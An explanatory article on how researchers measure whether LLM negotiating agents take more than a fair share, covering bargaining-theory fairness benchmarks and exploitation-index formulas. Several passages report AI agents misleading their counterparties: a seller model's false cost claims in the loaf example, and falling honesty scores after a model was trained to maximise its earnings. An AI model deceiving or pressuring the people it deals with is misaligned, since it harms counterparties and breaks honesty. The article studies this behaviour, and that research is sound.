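# Measuring whether LLM negotiators exploit their partners: fairness benchmarks and the exploitation index

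## What does it mean to say that one negotiator exploits another?

An exploitation index is a score that compares what a negotiator gained from a deal with what a stated principle of fairness would have given it. Researchers have begun to compute such scores for large language models (LLMs) because companies and individuals now let these models bargain for them. The score depends on a few ideas from bargaining theory and on the meaning of "exploit", a word that economists, game theorists and philosophers use in different ways.

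A small sale shows the difficulty. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 haggled over a loaf of white bread. The buyer could get a loaf elsewhere for $2.64, the seller could sell to the market for $1.32, and neither knew the other's figure. The buyer opened at $1.50 and the seller at $3.20. In the second round, the buyer raised its offer to $1.75 and added that the market sold loaves for under $2.65, which was true and nearly revealed its limit. The seller lowered its price to $2.85 and wrote that $1.50 barely covered the flour and time, although $1.50 was more than it could get from the market. In the fourth round, the seller wrote that it could not go below $2.30, and they settled at that price.

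The seller ended $0.98 better off than if it had walked away, and the buyer $0.34. Did the seller exploit the buyer? It took about three quarters of the available gain and made two false claims during the negotiation. But the buyer also gained, accepted the price, and had revealed its position early.

### What an LLM negotiator is

Both agents in the loaf negotiation were general-purpose models following a page of instructions. The experimenters gave each one a role, a description of the item, a short persona, a reservation price (the most a buyer will pay, or the least a seller will accept) and any information it was meant to have about the other side. In each round, the model wrote a few sentences of private strategy, then a message to the other agent and either a numerical offer or a refusal to deal. Both agents submitted at the same time. If the buyer's bid met or exceeded the seller's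 ask, the item sold at the midpoint of the two. The negotiation ended without a sale if this didn't happen within six rounds.

Offers need to be kept separate from messages because nobody can work out what a deal was worth without knowing its terms. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues observed in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) that a price mentioned in free conversation may be a binding offer, a suggestion or a remark about the market. Their agents therefore act through fixed commands for making an offer, accepting or rejecting one, sending a message, looking up past prices and quitting. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead let the agents talk freely and used a separate model, GPT-4o, to extract the latest price and decide whether the buyer had accepted it. This is closer to ordinary haggling, but a misreading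 by GPT-4o becomes an error in the result.

Instructions also differ in how tough a bargaining style they call for. Bergemann and colleagues prompt the agent to open aggressively and make progressively smaller concessions, so tough bargaining in their experiments comes partly from the prompt.

### Payoff, surplus and the Pareto frontier

A party's payoff, or utility, is a number measuring how much that party values an outcome. In a simple sale at price p, a buyer with reservation price b has a payoff of b − p, and a seller with reservation price s has a payoff of p − s. Experimenters assign b and s, so they can calculate both payoffs exactly.

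The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no deal, including any outside option. In the loaf game, a buyer who makes no deal can still get bread for $2.64. The buyer's payoff, b − p, counts only the saving over that alternative, so the disagreement payoff is zero for both sides. In other negotiations it may not be zero. For example, a firm that can earn $10 from another customer has a disagreement payoff of $10. A deal worth $12 to that firm gives it a surplus of only $2, because a party's surplus is what the deal gives it above its disagreement payoff. The joint surplus is the sum of the parties' surpluses, and for a single sale it equals b − s whatever the price.

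| Outcome for the loaf | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus | Joint surplus | Seller's part of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $1.50, the buyer's first bid | $1.14 | $0.18 | $1.32 | 14% |
| Sale at $1.98, the midpoint | $0.66 | $0.66 | $1.32 | 50% |
| Sale at $2.30, the actual price | $0.34 | $0.98 | $1.32 | 74% |
| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 | – |

Every sale in the table lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party can gain without another losing. Only the failure to trade lies off it. But when negotiators settle more than the price, they can also agree to a deal that is off the frontier. Suppose that slicing the loaf would cost the seller 5 cents and be worth 25 cents to the buyer. Selling the loaf unsliced at $2.30 is then off the frontier, because selling it sliced at $2.40 would leave the buyer 15 cents and the seller 5 cents better off.

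A negotiator can raise its payoff by finding a deal that is better for everyone or by taking a larger share of the existing deal. An exploitation index is meant to distinguish the two, which the payoff alone does not do.

### Taking more than a fair share

One negotiator exploits another, in the sense the index measures, when it takes more than its fair share. This definition is empty without a fairness benchmark, a rule that picks one outcome as fair. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' surpluses. For the loaf, this is the midpoint price, $1.98. They treat it as a descriptive reference point. If we go further and call it fair, each side's fair share is $0.66, and the seller took $0.32 too much.

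This calculation uses only the terms of the deal and the two parties' values. A seller who told the truth throughout and sold at $2.30 to a buyer in a hurry would get the same score.

### Profiting from a weak strategy

Game theorists use a similar word, "exploitability", for a different quantity, which is how much a strategy can lose to an opponent who responds optimally. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors is as exploitable as a player can be, even if no opponent has noticed yet, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. A player is not exploitable if they choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

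Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, set out the calculation for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. One starts from the value of the game, the average payoff that a player can guarantee by playing perfectly. One then fixes the player's actual strategy, finds the opponent's best response to it, and computes the player's average payoff against that response. The difference is what the strategy can lose. A more general version, which *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) gives, covers any number of players N:

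exploitability = (1/N) × the sum, over all players, of (best payoff the player could get by changing strategy alone − payoff the player gets now)

The result is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

Match results are a poor guide to exploitability. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent to play Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game, and tested it against a strong opponent produced by an equilibrium-seeking algorithm. The agent lost by 0.72 a game on average. Against a best response it would have lost about 2.4 a game, slightly more than an agent choosing its moves at random would have lost. Skill at beating weak players does not imply safety either. *StratFormer* (2026) points out that a best response to one opponent can itself be highly exploitable if it rests on a wrong model of that opponent. An agent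 could thus take far more than a fair share from one partner and lose heavily to the next.

Exploitability and the exploitation index can also give conflicting results for a single deal. Suppose the loaf game lasts one round and both sides know both limits. If the seller asks $2.30, the buyer can do no better than bid $2.30, because a lower bid loses the sale and a higher one raises the price. The same reasoning applies to the seller if the buyer bids $2.30. The two offers therefore form a Nash equilibrium, and exploitability is zero even though the seller takes 74% of the surplus. Matching offers at any other price between the two limits, such as $1.98, are also an equilibrium. Equilibrium in bargaining ensures that neither side could gain by changing only its own offer, but it often doesn't determine how the two sides split the surplus.

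*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, applies the game-theoretic idea to language models. It uses auctions, markets and public goods games that are simple enough to calculate the Nash equilibrium exactly. The paper compares the models' results with the equilibrium and also tests the models against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much and gave way under strategic pressure. They were also vulnerable to anchoring, in which an extreme opening figure shifts the other side's idea of a reasonable price towards it. They often reached inefficient outcomes, even in simple games.

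How bad it is to be exploitable depends on the game. Conceding too much in an auction loses money, but in a public goods game, players can be exploitable because they cooperate. In a textbook version, four players hold 10 coins each, whatever they put into a common pot doubles, and they divide the pot equally. Each coin in the pot returns only half a coin to its giver, so in equilibrium everyone gives nothing and keeps 10. If all four give everything, each ends with 20. Their generosity is exploitable, since a player who kept its coins while the other three gave everything would finish with 25, but most people would want cooperating agents to be this generous.

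### Taking wrongful advantage

In ordinary speech, exploiting people means taking wrongful advantage of them, and philosophers dispute what makes the advantage wrongful. The loaf seller's two false claims are weaker evidence of exploitation than they seem, because only the earlier one, about the flour, could have moved the price. The later claim was that the seller would not go below $2.30, but both sides submit at once, so the buyer had already bid $2.30 before it could read that claim.

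Across the whole experiment, misleading talk did not go together with large gains. In one set of trials, the seller knew both sides' limits and the buyer knew only its own. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, gave the Claude Opus 4.7 sellers an average of 1.04 out of 4 for honesty, where 1 means misleading without strictly lying. Those sellers took 28% of the surplus on average, and the less informed buyers took 69%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the offers. Uninformed agents opened beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials and finished ahead, while informed agents made more moderate opening offers and conceded more. A fair-share score would count the uninformed buyers as taking too much, though it is hard to see what they did wrong.

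The different senses of exploitation overlapped much more when Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as much as it could as a seller against an untrained copy of itself. Timbers and colleagues similarly approximate a best response by training an opponent against a fixed strategy, so the experiment roughly indicates how exploitable the untrained buyer was. With one of the two training methods, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. Training also lowered the sellers' honesty scores, by as much as 0.72 points. Miceli-Barone and colleagues still use words such as "lying" as metaphors and do not attribute genuine intentions to the models.

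### Why anyone wants the measure

Large firms such as Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate (MIT Sloan, 2026). One side of a deal may have a better agent than the other, which Zhu and colleagues call an "imbalanced game". They tested nine models as buyers and sellers of cars, electronics and property. When GPT-3.5, the weakest of the nine, was the buyer, changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percentage points.

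People who lose out in a negotiation may not notice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, some represented by the stronger Opus 4.5 and others by the smaller Haiku 4.5. The same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet participants rated the fairness of deals almost identically for the two models, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant balanced. If the parties do not notice such a gap, detecting it requires an outside standard. A price gap alone does not establish exploitation, because it shows only that one agent got more than another would have, and a fair price could lie anywhere between the two. Some people also do not want the best possible price, such as the participant who asked to come across as "nice and not a haggler".

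Joie Zhang's Princeton thesis, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), applies the same exploitation index, with explicit fairness benchmarks, to three games: dividing items, negotiating a diplomatic accord, and sharing the cost of common projects. A workshop paper of the same name by Zhang, Chen and colleagues uses more than 5,000 games and over 30 models to examine whether a more capable agent enlarges the joint surplus or takes an unfair share of it from weaker partners.

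## What is a fair share of a deal?

For a single sale like the loaf of bread, most fairness benchmarks give the midpoint price, because both sides count their gains in dollars and every dollar one side gives up goes to the other. The benchmarks start to differ when negotiators divide several things that they value differently.

Suppose Alice and Bob have to divide a bicycle, a lamp and a clock. Alice values them at 8, 1 and 1, and Bob at 5, 3 and 2. Each person's payoff is the total value of the items they get, and both get 0 if they don't reach a deal. There are eight possible allocations.

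| Alice gets | Bob gets | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lamp | Bicycle, clock | 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Clock | Bicycle, lamp | 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Lamp, clock | Bicycle | 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| Bicycle | Lamp, clock | 8 | 5 | 40 | 13 |
| Bicycle, lamp | Clock | 9 | 2 | 18 | 11 |
| Bicycle, clock | Lamp | 9 | 3 | 27 | 12 |
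| All three | Nothing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Giving Alice the bicycle and Bob the rest, written (8, 5), has the highest product, the highest total, and the highest payoff for whoever gets less. With only these eight options, the choice of benchmark hardly matters. It matters more if Alice and Bob can also agree to a lottery, such as tossing a coin for the bicycle. A lottery's payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so lotteries add payoffs between those of the eight allocations.

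### The Nash bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational people should expect to get from a chance to bargain. His answer is the rule that gave the midpoint price for the loaf. In symbols, with u for a party's payoff and d for its disagreement payoff, it maximises

(u for Alice − d for Alice) × (u for Bob − d for Bob)

Here both disagreement payoffs are zero, so this is the product in the table, and the solution is (8, 5). It stays there when lotteries are possible. Nash did not start from the product. He started from conditions that a solution should meet, called axioms, and proved that only this rule meets them all. The usual modern list has four:

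- Pareto optimality: the deal lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both get the same payoff.
- Invariance to rescaling: changing the units or the zero point of one party's payoffs does not change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

The invariance axiom comes from Nash's use of choices between gambles to measure payoffs. If Bob is indifferent between the lamp for certain and a 60% chance of the bicycle, the lamp is worth 60% as much to him as the bicycle. The numbers 3 and 5 express this, but so do 6 and 10. Bob's choices don't show whether he wants the bicycle more than Alice does. Doubling all of Bob's numbers doubles every product in the table, so the same allocation still has the highest product.

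The example also shows how the proof works. Dividing Alice's payoffs by 8 and Bob's by 5 turns (8, 5) into (1, 1). On this scale, no allocation or lottery has a total above 2. Suppose we enlarge the problem so that every pair of non-negative payoffs with a total of 2 or less is available. The larger problem is symmetric, so symmetry and Pareto optimality together require (1, 1). Removing the extra deals leaves (1, 1) available, so it must remain the solution. Converting back to the original units gives (8, 5).

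Nash explained symmetry as the assumption that the two people are "equal in bargaining skill". He also assumed that each fully knows the other's preferences, but the agents haggling over the loaf lacked this knowledge. The Nash share is therefore what a party could expect against an equally skilled partner if both fully knew each other's preferences.

Equally skilled bargainers can end up with different numerical gains. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By the values Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill's larger number does not show that he did better, because Nash regarded each man's scale of value as arbitrary. When both parties measure payoffs in money, Nash's solution gives them equal profits.

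### Kalai–Smorodinsky and the disputed axiom

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is the axiom that people dispute most. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of axioms also leads to a single solution. Their rule depends on m, the most that a party could get from any deal the other would still accept. It picks the point on the Pareto frontier where

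(u for Alice − d for Alice) / (m for Alice − d for Alice) = (u for Bob − d for Bob) / (m for Bob − d for Bob)

Each party gets the same fraction of its best possible surplus. Alice and Bob could each get at most 10, so the rule gives them equal payoffs of about 6.15. They can reach this with a lottery that gives Alice the bicycle and Bob the rest with probability 10/13, and gives Bob everything with probability 3/13.

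Suppose next that Bob has nowhere to keep the bicycle, so every deal must give it to Alice. The Nash solution remains (8, 5), as independence requires. But Bob's best possible payoff falls from 10 to 5, which moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to (8.4, 4.2). Bob loses almost a third of his payoff under that solution because he can no longer get the bicycle, though he probably would not have got it anyway. Critics consider that lost possibility irrelevant, while defenders count it as part of what Bob could reasonably hope for.

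The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution replaces the Nash solution's independence axiom with individual monotonicity. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) formulates this as the requirement that a party should not lose when new deals become available and nobody else's best possible payoff changes. The Nash solution can violate this. For example, two business partners might choose between (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) and lotteries over them. The Nash solution is (75, 75). If a new project makes (100, 70) possible, that becomes the Nash solution, because it raises the product of the payoffs from 5,625 to 7,000. The second partner loses 5 even though the partners' opportunities have only improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead raises both partners' payoffs to about 76.9.

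Neither axiom is obviously more important. Treutlein finds independence appealing and doubts that Kalai–Smorodinsky is fairer, since an equal division of gains makes sense only if the parties have a common currency. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024) avoid the dispute in *Bargaining via Weber's law*. They model players who accept a small proportional loss from their preferred payoff, and derive a weighted Nash solution without assuming independence.

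### Equal gains and the largest total

The egalitarian solution, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), maximises the smaller of the two surpluses. When lotteries can fill in the frontier, this usually makes the surpluses equal. For Alice and Bob it gives (6.15, 6.15), which matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution only because their best possible payoffs happen to be equal.

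Shea and Yu (2024), in *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, built a language-model negotiator that aims for this solution. It sells a used car. The seller will take no less than $12,500 and the buyer will pay no more than $13,500, so the target price is $13,000. They gave both sides a disagreement payoff of $100, because people often prefer no deal to one that gives them very little. The Nash solution would give the same price, since both payoffs are in dollars.

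A fourth benchmark maximises the total payoff. For Alice and Bob this gives (8, 5), with a total of 13. If their payoffs were in dollars and they could pay each other, Alice could then give Bob $1.50, leaving each with $6.50. In Nash's solution for bargaining with money, the parties likewise choose the deal with the largest total and use a payment to equalise their gains. Without payments, the total-payoff rule does not specify how the parties should share the total.

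Both the egalitarian and the total-payoff rules compare one party's numbers directly with the other's, so rescaling can change the result. Suppose we double Bob's values to 10, 6 and 4, which describes the same preferences. The total-payoff rule now gives Bob everything, because 20 is more than the 18 from the original allocation. The egalitarian rule takes from Bob, because he now appears to be doing well. The result is a lottery worth 8.4 to each party, which is 4.2 for Bob on his old scale. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules give the same deals as before.

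An experimenter who uses either rule must therefore decide that a point means the same to both negotiators. This is reasonable when points stand for money. Experimenters often make everyone's values add up to the same number instead, as they do for Alice and Bob, but that is also a judgement about how to compare people. The total-payoff rule can also select a deal that leaves one party worse off than no deal, a problem Treutlein raises against adding up normalised payoffs.

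### Items that cannot be divided

People rarely want to settle an inheritance by lottery, even though lotteries are convenient in theory. For indivisible items, researchers often test whether an allocation is envy-free, meaning that neither party would prefer the other's items. This is sometimes impossible, for example when two people both want the only item. A weaker standard, envy-freeness up to one item, requires that removing some single item from the other party's bundle would end any envy.

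If Alice gets the bicycle and Bob gets the clock and the lamp, there is no envy, since Bob values both bundles at 5. If Alice also took the clock, Bob would envy her, because he values her bundle at 7 and his lamp at 3. The allocation would still pass the weaker test, because without the bicycle Alice would have only the clock, which Bob values at 2. If Alice took the bicycle and the lamp, the allocation would fail the weaker test, because Bob would have only the clock and would prefer Alice's lamp even without the bicycle.

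This test is not enough. Giving Bob the bicycle and Alice the lamp and clock also passes, although swapping the bundles would raise Alice's payoff from 2 to 8 and leave Bob's unchanged. Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) proved in *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* that, when each party's values add up across items, maximising the product of payoffs always gives an allocation that is both Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one item.

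Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods, switched to maximising the product in May 2016. One user, who had more than 30 pieces of inherited furniture to share with three brothers, had tried the site's demo with three people and five equally valued goods. The old algorithm gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. Maximising the product gives two people two goods each and the third person one.

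*Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (Celine, Suksompong and Teh, 2026) proves that, among rules that maximise a continuous, increasing function of the parties' payoffs, only the product rule always gives envy-freeness up to one item. No other rule in this class always meets the standard even if it is relaxed to two items, or a hundred.

To see why, suppose ten identical vouchers are each worth 1 to Alice and 9 to Bob. Maximising the product gives them five each. Maximising the total gives Bob all ten. The egalitarian rule gives Alice nine and Bob one, so that both have a payoff of 9, but Bob would envy Alice until eight vouchers were removed from her share. With more vouchers and a wider difference in values, the imbalance can grow without limit. Kalai–Smorodinsky also gives five each here, but it falls outside the theorem because it also uses each party's best possible payoff. The theorem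 covers all possible values, and other rules can give the same guarantee when values are restricted. For instance, a rule based on harmonic sums also guarantees envy-freeness up to one item when all values are whole numbers.

### Why bargainers might reach the Nash solution

The axioms describe only a good outcome, but a second argument for the Nash solution starts from the bargaining itself. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. If one player refuses a proposal, time passes and that player makes the next one. Both would rather have a given share today than tomorrow.

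Suppose each delay makes the dollar worth 10% less to both players, and let x be the share a proposer keeps. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth 0.9x now. The first proposer must offer that much to be accepted, so 1 − x = 0.9x and the proposer keeps about 53 cents. This split is the only equilibrium in which neither player relies on a threat it would not carry out. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the division approaches 50–50, the Nash solution.

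*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) reviews this result and several variations. If the players differ in patience, the more patient one gets more. When offers come quickly, a player who discounts the future at half the other's rate gets two thirds of the dollar. If the players are pressed to agree because talks might collapse, the outcome is the ordinary Nash solution, with the payoffs from a collapse as the disagreement point. Another model supports the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but it needs an auction for the right to propose first and a referee to run a lottery. Binmore and colleagues question whether this counts as bargaining in the usual sense.

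The link to Nash is weaker when the parties cannot divide things finely. If the players can split the dollar only into whole cents and both are extremely patient, any division can be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues think this case is unusual for money, but goods such as bicycles are much harder to divide.

Predicting a deal is also different from calling it fair. Binmore and colleagues say that their theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. *Fair Bargains* accepts that Nash's axioms are not criteria for a fair arbitrator, but defends his solution using a principle called Suppes–Sen dominance, which rejects an outcome if another is better once we ignore who gets which payoff. Nash's is the only solution that always satisfies this principle and is unaffected by rescaling the payoffs.

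In the bicycle example, we can multiply Bob's values by 1.3 without changing his preferences. Kalai–Smorodinsky then gives Alice 6.15 and Bob 8, while Nash gives Alice 8 and Bob 6.5. The higher payoff is the same in both deals, but the lower one is better under Nash, so someone who did not know whether they would be Alice or Bob would have reason to choose the Nash deal. This argument is less persuasive if the two scales are not comparable, because then we can't treat a payoff of 8 for Alice as equal to a payoff of 8 for Bob.

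### What an outside option does to the fair share

With the original values, suppose Alice can take another offer worth 7 to her if she and Bob fail to agree. Her disagreement payoff rises from 0 to 7, while Bob's stays at 0. At (8, 5), Alice's surplus is only 1, so the product of the surpluses is 1 × 5 = 5. If Alice gets the clock as well, the payoffs are (9, 3) and the product is 2 × 3 = 6. Among the eight allocations, the Nash solution therefore moves to (9, 3).

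With lotteries it moves to (8.75, 3.5). Alice gets the bicycle, Bob gets the lamp, and Alice has a 75% chance of getting the clock. The other benchmarks change by different amounts:

| Benchmark, with lotteries | No outside option | Alice has an outside option worth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (8, 5) | (8.75, 3.5) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (6.15, 6.15) | (8.81, 3.39) |
| Egalitarian | (6.15, 6.15) | (9.25, 2.25) |
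| Maximum total payoff | (8, 5) | (8, 5) |

Bob's fair share under Nash has fallen by 30%, although the items and the value each party places on them haven't changed. Similarly, if the buyer of the loaf had found another shop selling bread for $2.00, the "fair" price would have dropped from $1.98 to $1.66.

It is not obvious that Alice's other offer should count this way. In the alternating-offers model, an outside option affects the deal only if it is better than what the party would get by bargaining. Alice can already expect 8 from Bob, so her threat to leave for 7 is not credible and the deal should stay at (8, 5). If the other offer were worth 8.5, Bob would have to match it, giving payoffs of (8.5, 4). Treating 8.5 as Alice's disagreement payoff would instead give a Nash solution of (9.25, 2.25).

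Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the two approaches with real bargainers. They criticised the common practice of using outside options as disagreement payoffs, and their results favoured the prediction that an option has no effect unless someone would take it. However, this prediction assumes that a player can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If a player can leave as soon as the other refuses, as in a quick telephone deal, there are several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in some of them.

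The right disagreement point therefore depends on how talks can end. The value of Alice's other offer belongs in her disagreement payoff if talks might collapse by accident and force her to take it, but it may not if she would have to choose to leave. The choice of disagreement point affects whether a deal counts as fair. When Alice accepts (8, 5), she gets exactly her fair share under one approach and 0.75 less than that under the other.

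### The objection to rewarding a strong fallback

The philosopher John Rawls objected to using Nash bargaining as a model of justice. As *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* summarises it, the results depend on "threat advantage", meaning a party gets more because it has less to lose if talks fail. Rawls also objected that there are several bargaining solutions and no clear way to choose among them.

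Threat advantage is most troubling when one party can make the other's position worse. Suppose Alice has no outside option but Bob has one worth 3. The Nash solution with lotteries is then (5.6, 6.5). If Alice can destroy Bob's alternative before they negotiate, the solution returns to (8, 5). Alice's fair share rises by 2.4 because she harmed Bob, and a benchmark that takes the new disagreement point as given will not detect the problem.

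Poverty can have a similar effect even when both disagreement payoffs are zero. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100. Alice is rich, so each extra dollar is worth the same to her. Bob is poor, so the first few dollars matter to him far more than the last few, and his payoff is the square root of the money he gets. The Nash solution gives Alice about $67 and Bob $33. Bob gets less because his need makes him less willing to risk ending up with nothing.

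Replacing Nash with another surplus-based rule would not remove the problem. In the example where Alice's outside option is worth 7, the egalitarian solution leaves Bob with even less than Nash does, because it gives both parties equal gains over their outside options. The total-payoff rule still gives Bob 5, but only because Alice still prefers that deal to leaving.

Ignoring outside options is not a good answer either, since Alice has no reason to accept a deal worth less than 7. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* proposes keeping the bargaining framework but choosing the disagreement points by a moral rule, treating them as rights that both parties hold equally. Bob's share would then not shrink if Alice destroyed his alternative. But someone would have to decide before the negotiation what each party is entitled to, and neither Nash's axioms nor Rubinstein's model can settle that.

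## How is an exploitation index calculated?

Once an experimenter has chosen a fairness benchmark, scoring a negotiation takes five steps:

1. Fix each party's payoffs and disagreement point.
2. Compute the fair share that the benchmark gives each party.
3. Let the agents negotiate, and record the deal.
4. Compare each party's payoff with its fair share.
5. Combine the scores from many games.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same index to all three of their games, but the benchmark varies. When agents divide items or negotiate a diplomatic accord, the benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution. When they fund common projects, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays in proportion to how much it values a project. The thesis abstract names these benchmarks, but neither it nor the workshop paper's abstract gives a formula for the index. The formulas below are general forms of an exploitation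 index and may differ from Zhang's.

### Setting up the game and recording the deal

Payoffs are simplest when the experimenter assigns points to items. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) tests LLM agents on ten games. In one of them, two players divide books, hats and basketballs. Each player has private whole-number values for the items. They take turns proposing a division, and both get zero if they run out of turns. The experimenter knows both sets of values, so they can calculate a fair share that neither player could work out alone.

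Business contracts take more work. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models bargain over a quantity of goods and a total payment. The seller makes each unit for $30 and the buyer resells it for $60, but the buyer cannot be sure how many it will sell. The payoffs are

buyer's profit = $60 × expected sales − payment

seller's profit = payment − $30 × quantity

In one version, demand averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10, and an order of 40 gives the largest joint surplus. The buyer can expect to sell about 36 units for $2,161 in total, and the seller spends $1,200 making all 40, so the joint surplus is about $961. Both sides get zero without a deal, so the Nash solution would give each about $480.

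Small mistakes at this stage affect the scores. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) re-ran a benchmark in which six parties negotiate over a construction project. Each party has a score out of 100 for every possible deal and a threshold below which it should refuse. The original evaluation script lowered one party's threshold by 10 points, so it could count a deal as acceptable when that party should have refused it. When the lead party made no valid proposal in the final round, a bug also made the script use that party's last valid proposal instead, which inflated the success rate.

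Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to read the final terms from each conversation, then checked a sample with a second model. The two models disagreed about the payment in one of 276 deals, because the contract gave the price per unit instead of the total. A search of the full dataset found four such contracts, which they corrected. Such errors are rare but large. If a program reads $45 a unit for 40 units as a total payment of $45, the seller appears to have lost $1,155.

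### Comparing a payoff with a fair share

Let u be a party's payoff, f its fair share, d its disagreement payoff and S the joint surplus of the fair deal. The table applies four formulas to Alice and Bob, using the Nash solution (8, 5) as the fair deal. Both disagreement payoffs are zero, so S is 13.

| Form | Formula | Alice at (9, 3) | Bob at (9, 3) | Alice at (2, 5) | Bob at (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
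| Difference | u − f | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| Ratio | (u − d) / (f − d) | 1.125 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Difference divided by joint surplus | (u − f) / S | +7.7% | −15.4% | −46.2% | 0% |
| Partner shortfall | partner's f − partner's u | 2 | −1 | 0 | 6 |

The payoffs are (9, 3) when Alice gets the clock as well as the bicycle. This puts her 12.5% above her fair share and Bob 40% below his. Bob loses more than Alice gains because the clock is worth 2 to him and only 1 to her.

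The payoffs are (2, 5) when Bob gets the bicycle and Alice gets the lamp and clock. Bob has exactly his fair share, so the first three formulas show no gain for him. But Alice is 6 below hers, even though swapping the bundles would not lower Bob's payoff. Partner shortfall therefore indicates exploitation. If exploiting someone means taking more than a fair share, however, Bob has not exploited Alice. Two agents who overlooked the better deal would get the same scores.

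With two parties, a party's own gain is a stricter test than its partner's shortfall. The Nash solution lies on the Pareto frontier, so neither party can exceed its fair share without the other falling short, but a party can fall short of its fair share without the other exceeding its own. With more than two parties, one party's gain above its fair share still means that at least one other party falls short, but not that all the others do.

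A change of units also affects the formulas differently. Doubling all of Bob's values doubles his shortfall at (9, 3) from 2 to 4, but the shortfall is still 40% of his fair share. Alice's difference divided by the joint surplus falls from 1/13 to 1/18, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A score expressed as a proportion of the fair share suits the Nash solution best, because neither depends on units.

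The ratio should compare surpluses, meaning payoffs minus outside options, rather than raw payoffs. Suppose Alice has an outside option worth 7, which makes the Nash payoffs (8.75, 3.5) when lotteries are possible. If she and Bob settle on (9, 3), her payoff is 3% above her fair share, but her surplus of 2 is 14% above the fair surplus of 1.75. The raw-payoff ratio makes the deal look fairer because it includes the 7 points Alice could have had anyway.

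Changing the benchmark can matter more than changing the formula. Without the outside option, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives Alice and Bob 6.15 each. Measured against that benchmark, even the Nash deal gives Alice 30% more than her fair share and Bob 19% less.

The choice of baseline can even reverse who seems to have gained. Liang and Xu told both agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. In one setting, each round reduced the buyer's payoff by 60% and the seller's by only 10%. The buyers got 40% of the surplus on average, which is 10 percentage points less than an equal split but 27 points more than the 13% that the game's equilibrium predicts for such an impatient buyer. Liang and Xu use the equilibrium to judge competence, not fairness. Still, anyone who thinks a more patient party deserves more would say these buyers did well.

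### Separating the size of the deal from its division

Alice's gain of 1 point at (9, 3) combines two changes. The joint surplus falls from 13 to 12, and her part of it rises from 8/13, or 61.5%, to 9/12, or 75%. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa faced a similar problem in 1955 when comparing the death rates of populations with different age structures. As *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) explains, she divided the difference into two parts and treated the two populations symmetrically. The same approach works for a deal:

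effect of size = change in joint surplus × average of the two shares

effect of division = change in share × average of the two joint surpluses

For Alice, the effect of size is −1 × 0.683 = −0.68. The effect of division is 0.135 × 12.5 = +1.68. These add up to her gain of 1.

| Party and outcome | Effect of size | Effect of division | Difference from fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice at (9, 3) | −0.68 | +1.68 | +1 |
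| Bob at (9, 3) | −0.32 | −1.68 | −2 |
| Alice at (2, 5) | −2.70 | −3.30 | −6 |
| Bob at (2, 5) | −3.30 | +3.30 | 0 |

At (9, 3), Alice takes 1.68 points from Bob, and the two share a loss of 1 point because the deal is less efficient. The split also explains Bob's zero at (2, 5), where he gets a much larger part of a much smaller deal and the two effects cancel.

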